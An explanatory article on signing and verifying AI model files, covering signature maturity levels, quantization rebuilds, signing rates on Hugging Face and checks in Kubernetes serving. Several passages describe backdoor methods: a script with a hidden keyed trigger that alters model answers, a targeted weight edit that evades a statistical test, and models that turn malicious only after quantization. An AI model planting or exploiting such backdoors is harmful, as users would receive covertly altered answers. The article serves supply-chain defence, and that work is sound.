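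A dishonest employee could also alter the model between training and signing, and NVIDIA's procedure does not protect against this. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing both at the end of training and at publication, so that anyone with both signatures can see whether the hashes changed in between. But if the release team compressed the weights before publishing them, the hashes would differ, and anyone comparing them would need a record of that step to know why.

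The best-known case in ordinary software is the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that the company's backdoored libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but the attackers didn't need the key. They added the backdoor while the company's build system was compiling the software, and SolarWinds then signed the result. Pearcy concludes that users should scan models as well as verify them, an argument that holds even though Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner.

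A model with a valid signature can still be the wrong model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute a different model signed by the same publisher. If a company has signed both a medical model and a small chatbot, a check of only the signer's identity will accept the chatbot in place of the medical model. Kliukovkin suggests that the user's policy should also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version.

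### The Coalition for Secure AI's three levels

The coalition, an industry group, treats a signature as a way of attaching a name to a claim. A publisher can claim that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that it has some property, such as a score on a test. The group proposes that organisations adopt these claims in three stages, which it calls maturity levels:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What a user can check |
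|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The hashes of the model's files | Whether these are the files the signer signed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the earlier models and other components it depends on | Which base model the signer says it used |
| 3. Structured attestations | Details of training, testing and compliance, in a form software can read | Whether the model meets the user's own rules, for example on training data |

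Judging by their verification instructions, IBM's and NVIDIA's signatures provide the first level. When the coalition published the proposal in September 2025, the `model_signing` developers still planned to add signed build records in future releases.

The higher levels would help against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, since an attacker would have to falsify several records consistently. They help less against a malicious publisher, who can sign a false account of the training data as easily as a false test score. The coalition responds that users can stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim, but someone first has to discover that the claim is false. Test results that an independent laboratory signs with its own key would be stronger evidence, and the proposal lets other parties add claims this way.

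Most publishers do not yet provide even unsigned records of this kind. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others had no base model to name, but every trained model had training data. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 45.3% of the people who use such models and 40.0% of those who produce them listed undocumented base models as a barrier to tracing a model's origin. An organisation that insisted on level 2 today would have few models to choose from.

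### Files outside the signature

Software built around a model often includes scripts that prepare the user's question and format the answer. If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can change these scripts without invalidating the signature.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, demonstrated such an attack. They wrote a script and a matching configuration file that together change a model's answers:

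1. The script contains a hidden marker. The configuration file contains two hashes, one made from the marker with a secret key and the other a SHA-256 hash of the script, ignoring spacing and comments.
2. Each time the model answers a question, the script computes both hashes again.
3. If both match, the script adds text to the answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

Someone who reads only the configuration file sees two meaningless strings of digits. The added text was a harmless banner, but the same method could reword a warning or reorder a list of recommendations.

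The researchers tried the attack with 15 models without altering any weights. They counted an attack as successful if the added text was still visible in the final output. The next table gives the range of success rates across the models, before and after a defence that signed the weights or packages but not the script and configuration file.

| Models | No defence | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|
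| Five recent models used for the main results | 91–100% | 75–82% |
| Ten additional models | 90–100% | 73–81% |

The drop in the rate is odd, because verifying unchanged weights should not affect a script that runs after the model. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, but that does not explain why signing would make a difference. The drop is therefore poor evidence that partial signing gives some protection, and they themselves report that it does not block the attack.

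The demonstration is also limited in practice because the secret key isn't in the published files, so whoever runs the software has to supply it through the settings. Someone who only downloaded the files would see normal answers. A simpler malicious script could work without the key, but a reviewer would find it more easily.

According to Arif and colleagues, signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack "by construction". They did not test this, but it follows directly from how manifests work. The claim assumes that an honest publisher signed the bundle. The paper's attacker is a developer who uploads a tainted copy of a model, and that developer could sign the tainted bundle too. The check would then fail only for users who require the signer to be the original publisher.

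OMS covers the whole model folder by default, so no file stored there is left unsigned. But many developers copy the surrounding script from a tutorial or another repository, or edit it after downloading the model. For these cases, Arif and colleagues propose a filter that hashes the script each time the model runs and compares the result with a trusted hash. The filter could catch changes made after a signature check has passed, but someone still has to provide the trusted hash.

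### Why doesn't a quantized model match the signed original?

People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save space. The model's original publisher often didn't make that version. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantize and redistribute models now influence a meaningful portion of what typical users can run.

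Quantization divides the weights into blocks and stores each block as a set of small whole numbers, called codes, and a shared scale. Multiplying a code by the scale gives an approximate weight. In a simplified example, a block with the weights 0.11, −0.32 and 0.27 and a scale of 0.08 is stored as the codes 1, −4 and 3, which stand for 0.08, −0.32 and 0.24. The quantized file's bytes differ from the original's, so its hash is different and the original publisher's signature cannot be used to verify it.

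The person who made the quantized file can sign it, but that signature shows only who published the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To confirm that the file is a faithful conversion, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the hashes.

#### What does a rebuild need?

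Liu and Tsai write the quantized file as

> *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *T* is the conversion program and *W* the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* sets the precision of each array, and *C* is calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. *M* covers the tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts, and *E* is the environment, including the program's version, the compiler and the type of processor. A rebuild can fail if any of these differs.

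The environment matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a program computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 and keeps three significant digits. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only after subtracting, the answer is 0.0088. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once, and others don't, so two conversions can produce slightly different scales, and therefore different files, even if nobody tampered with either.

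Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that had weight files, none recorded enough about the environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion without guessing. This is partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Only 19 of the repositories' descriptions named the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program. For up to 148 of the repositories, the weights and any calibration data were publicly available, so the missing record was the only obstacle to repeating the conversion.

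The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, comparing the weights but not the descriptive data. They reproduced one file from the published information alone. When they added the exact recipe and the compiler's rounding setting, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM one. The earlier result of zero out of 198 therefore doesn't mean the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai count at least three of the 198 that someone could rebuild by guessing the environment.

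Calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's data from the same sample text and got values that typically differed from the published ones by about 0.006%. That difference changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays after quantization. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to release the calibration file itself.

#### Can small differences hide tampering?

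If honest rebuilds can differ, an attacker can try to pass off tampering as a rounding difference. Liu and Tsai looked for statistical differences between the two. Rounding usually moved a weight by much less than one quantization step, while changing the weight's quantized code moved it by at least a full step. Their test could detect evenly scattered changes only above a threshold. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could hide about two million small edits, just under 0.2% of the affected weights.

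A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. The researchers slightly altered the numbers associated with one word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the statistical test did not detect the change. They concluded that users should rely on exact rebuilding rather than judging whether a difference looks innocent.

Checking a random sample of the file is no substitute. If a file has *N* blocks, an attacker has changed *m* of them and the checker rebuilds *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is approximately

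> 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

when the sample is a small part of the file. For a file with 4.3 million blocks, of which 1,000 are altered, checking about 13,000 gives a 95% chance of detection. If the attacker altered only one block, the checker would have to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance.

#### The proposed manifest

Liu and Tsai propose that the person who quantizes a model sign a manifest of everything that went into it: the hash of the full-precision weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the environment and the non-weight parts. Ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat the conversion, because independent rebuilders would do so and publish signed results in a transparency log. Rebuilders already do similar work for Debian, where over 96% of the packages in one release are reproducible.

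One compiler setting would make this much easier. With it, four types of quantized file came out identical on both kinds of processor, and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed (from 10.744 to 10.750). As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default. Even with it, some blocks containing only zeros differed between the two kinds of processor. The researchers also tried to rebuild two 4-bit files that a publisher had made with an older version of the program, but none of their attempts matched. Publishers would therefore still need to record the environment.

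Rebuilding a file shows only that the conversion was faithful. In the study, the starting point was usually a full-precision GGUF file that the converter had made from the original model. To trace the file back to the model the original publisher signed, a rebuilder has to reproduce that earlier conversion too. The researchers tried this for one repository and succeeded. Rebuilding also can't expose an attack in which the original publisher trains a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. An honest rebuild would reproduce the malicious file exactly, so detecting the attack would require testing the quantized model's behaviour.

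### How many models have signatures?

For most models on Hugging Face, there was no signature to check when researchers last counted. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) made a larger count of individual commits and compared Hugging Face with three services for ordinary software. These are its results for 2023:

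| Service | Share signed | Valid signatures among those | Signing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Required |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a built-in tool |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Optional, withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.06% | 23.9% | Optional |

About 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face were signed, and the hub marked only 296 of those as verified. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them. Some publishers may not have added their key to their profile.

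Programmers sign ordinary source code much more often. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. That figure probably overstates how often people sign commits themselves, because GitHub automatically signs changes made through its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded those changes and found correct signatures on 9.65% of the commits users pushed themselves in the repositories it sampled.

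The Hugging Face figures are old for such a fast-growing hub, and they predate the first full release of `model_signing` in April 2025. They also count signatures on commits, whereas an OMS signature is a separate file. The current share of signed models could be higher, but these studies don't measure it.

The comparison with Maven Central suggests that a hub's rules matter more than publishers' awareness of attacks. The researchers found no clear increase in signing on any of the services after the SolarWinds attack, or on Docker Hub after a break-in there. Maven Central, which requires signatures, had a high signing rate throughout. But more than a quarter of its signatures failed the researchers' check, mostly because of expired or missing public keys. Some of the expired keys may have been valid when the publisher signed. Docker Hub's tool always creates signatures correctly, but few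 people use it. To get useful signatures, a hub would probably need to require them and provide a tool that handles the keys.

### Who checks a model when a server downloads it?

Companies often run models with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs on groups of servers. Before Kubernetes starts a program, an admission controller can inspect the request and reject it. Tools such as Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller use this step to verify signatures on container images, the packages that hold the programs.

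Models are often downloaded too late for this check. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. In KServe, a helper program downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the request. The request contains the model's address, which may begin with `s3://` or `hf://`, but not its files, so the admission controller can't check them. If an attacker replaces the files at that address, the server starts normally and uses the replacements. Kliukovkin found that enforcing model signatures on this route still had to be done manually.

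Packaging the model as a container image largely solves the problem, because the request can then include the image's hash and an admission controller can check its signature. KServe supports this, but a company has to repackage every model it uses. For other models, the options are more limited:

| Tool | What it can check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno and policy-controller | Signatures on container images | Cannot see a model that the server downloads later |
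| Sigstore's model-validation-operator | The OMS signature of a model already on disk | Works only where an administrator has turned it on, and cannot require a particular hash |
| Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe | A hash or OMS signature, inside the program that downloads the model | Still under review when the study appeared |

Under the proposal, a company could choose to block unverified models or only log a warning. In blocking mode, a missing signature or a crashed verifier would stop the server from starting.

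Hashing a model during the download takes too little time to justify skipping it. Kliukovkin timed the download of a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Without hashing, the download took about 37 minutes. Computing the SHA-256 hash as the data arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash the data faster than the disk and network could deliver it. Hashing the file after the download added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file again. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so hashing might cause a noticeable delay on much faster storage. Kliukovkin also didn't measure how long it takes to verify a signature, though that time should not grow with the size of the model.

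Another program with access to the same storage could still alter the model after the start-up check passes. If the model program crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't run the download step again, so nothing rechecks the files.

### Does it help if only a few publishers sign?

Signing arguably achieves little when only some publishers do it. If most models are unsigned, a missing signature raises no suspicion, and software that rejected every unsigned model would be almost unusable. An attacker can therefore imitate a publisher that doesn't sign, or upload an unsigned model under a new name. Quantized copies weaken the benefit further, because a signature on the original doesn't cover them.

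The opposing argument is that people's use is concentrated in a small number of models. Jiang and colleagues found that downloads on Hugging Face fell off rapidly after the most popular models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, only 7.7% of the models had at least one "like". Quantized models show a similar pattern, as the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from just 61 publishers. If those 61 and the major laboratories signed their files, a large share of downloads would probably have a signature, even if the hub's other publishers did nothing.

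A model's signature protects only the users who check it. If signed models account for a share *s* of downloads, and users or their software check a share *c* of those, the protected share of all downloads is *s* × *c*. Suppose signed models account for 60% of downloads, but only 2% of those downloads are checked. Then 1.2% of all downloads are protected. Persuading every remaining publisher to sign would raise this to only 2%, while software that automatically checked half of the signed downloads would raise it to 30%.

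These percentages are invented, but *c* is probably small, since rates of hash checking and pinning are low. Signing the most popular models first makes sense. After that, getting download programs to check those signatures automatically would do more good than collecting signatures for thousands of rarely used models.

Signing can also work well for one publisher even when few others sign. A company that uses only IBM's Granite models can require IBM's signature on every download. To enforce this automatically, the download program needs a list of the publishers that always sign and the identities they sign with, and it must get that list from outside the model repository.
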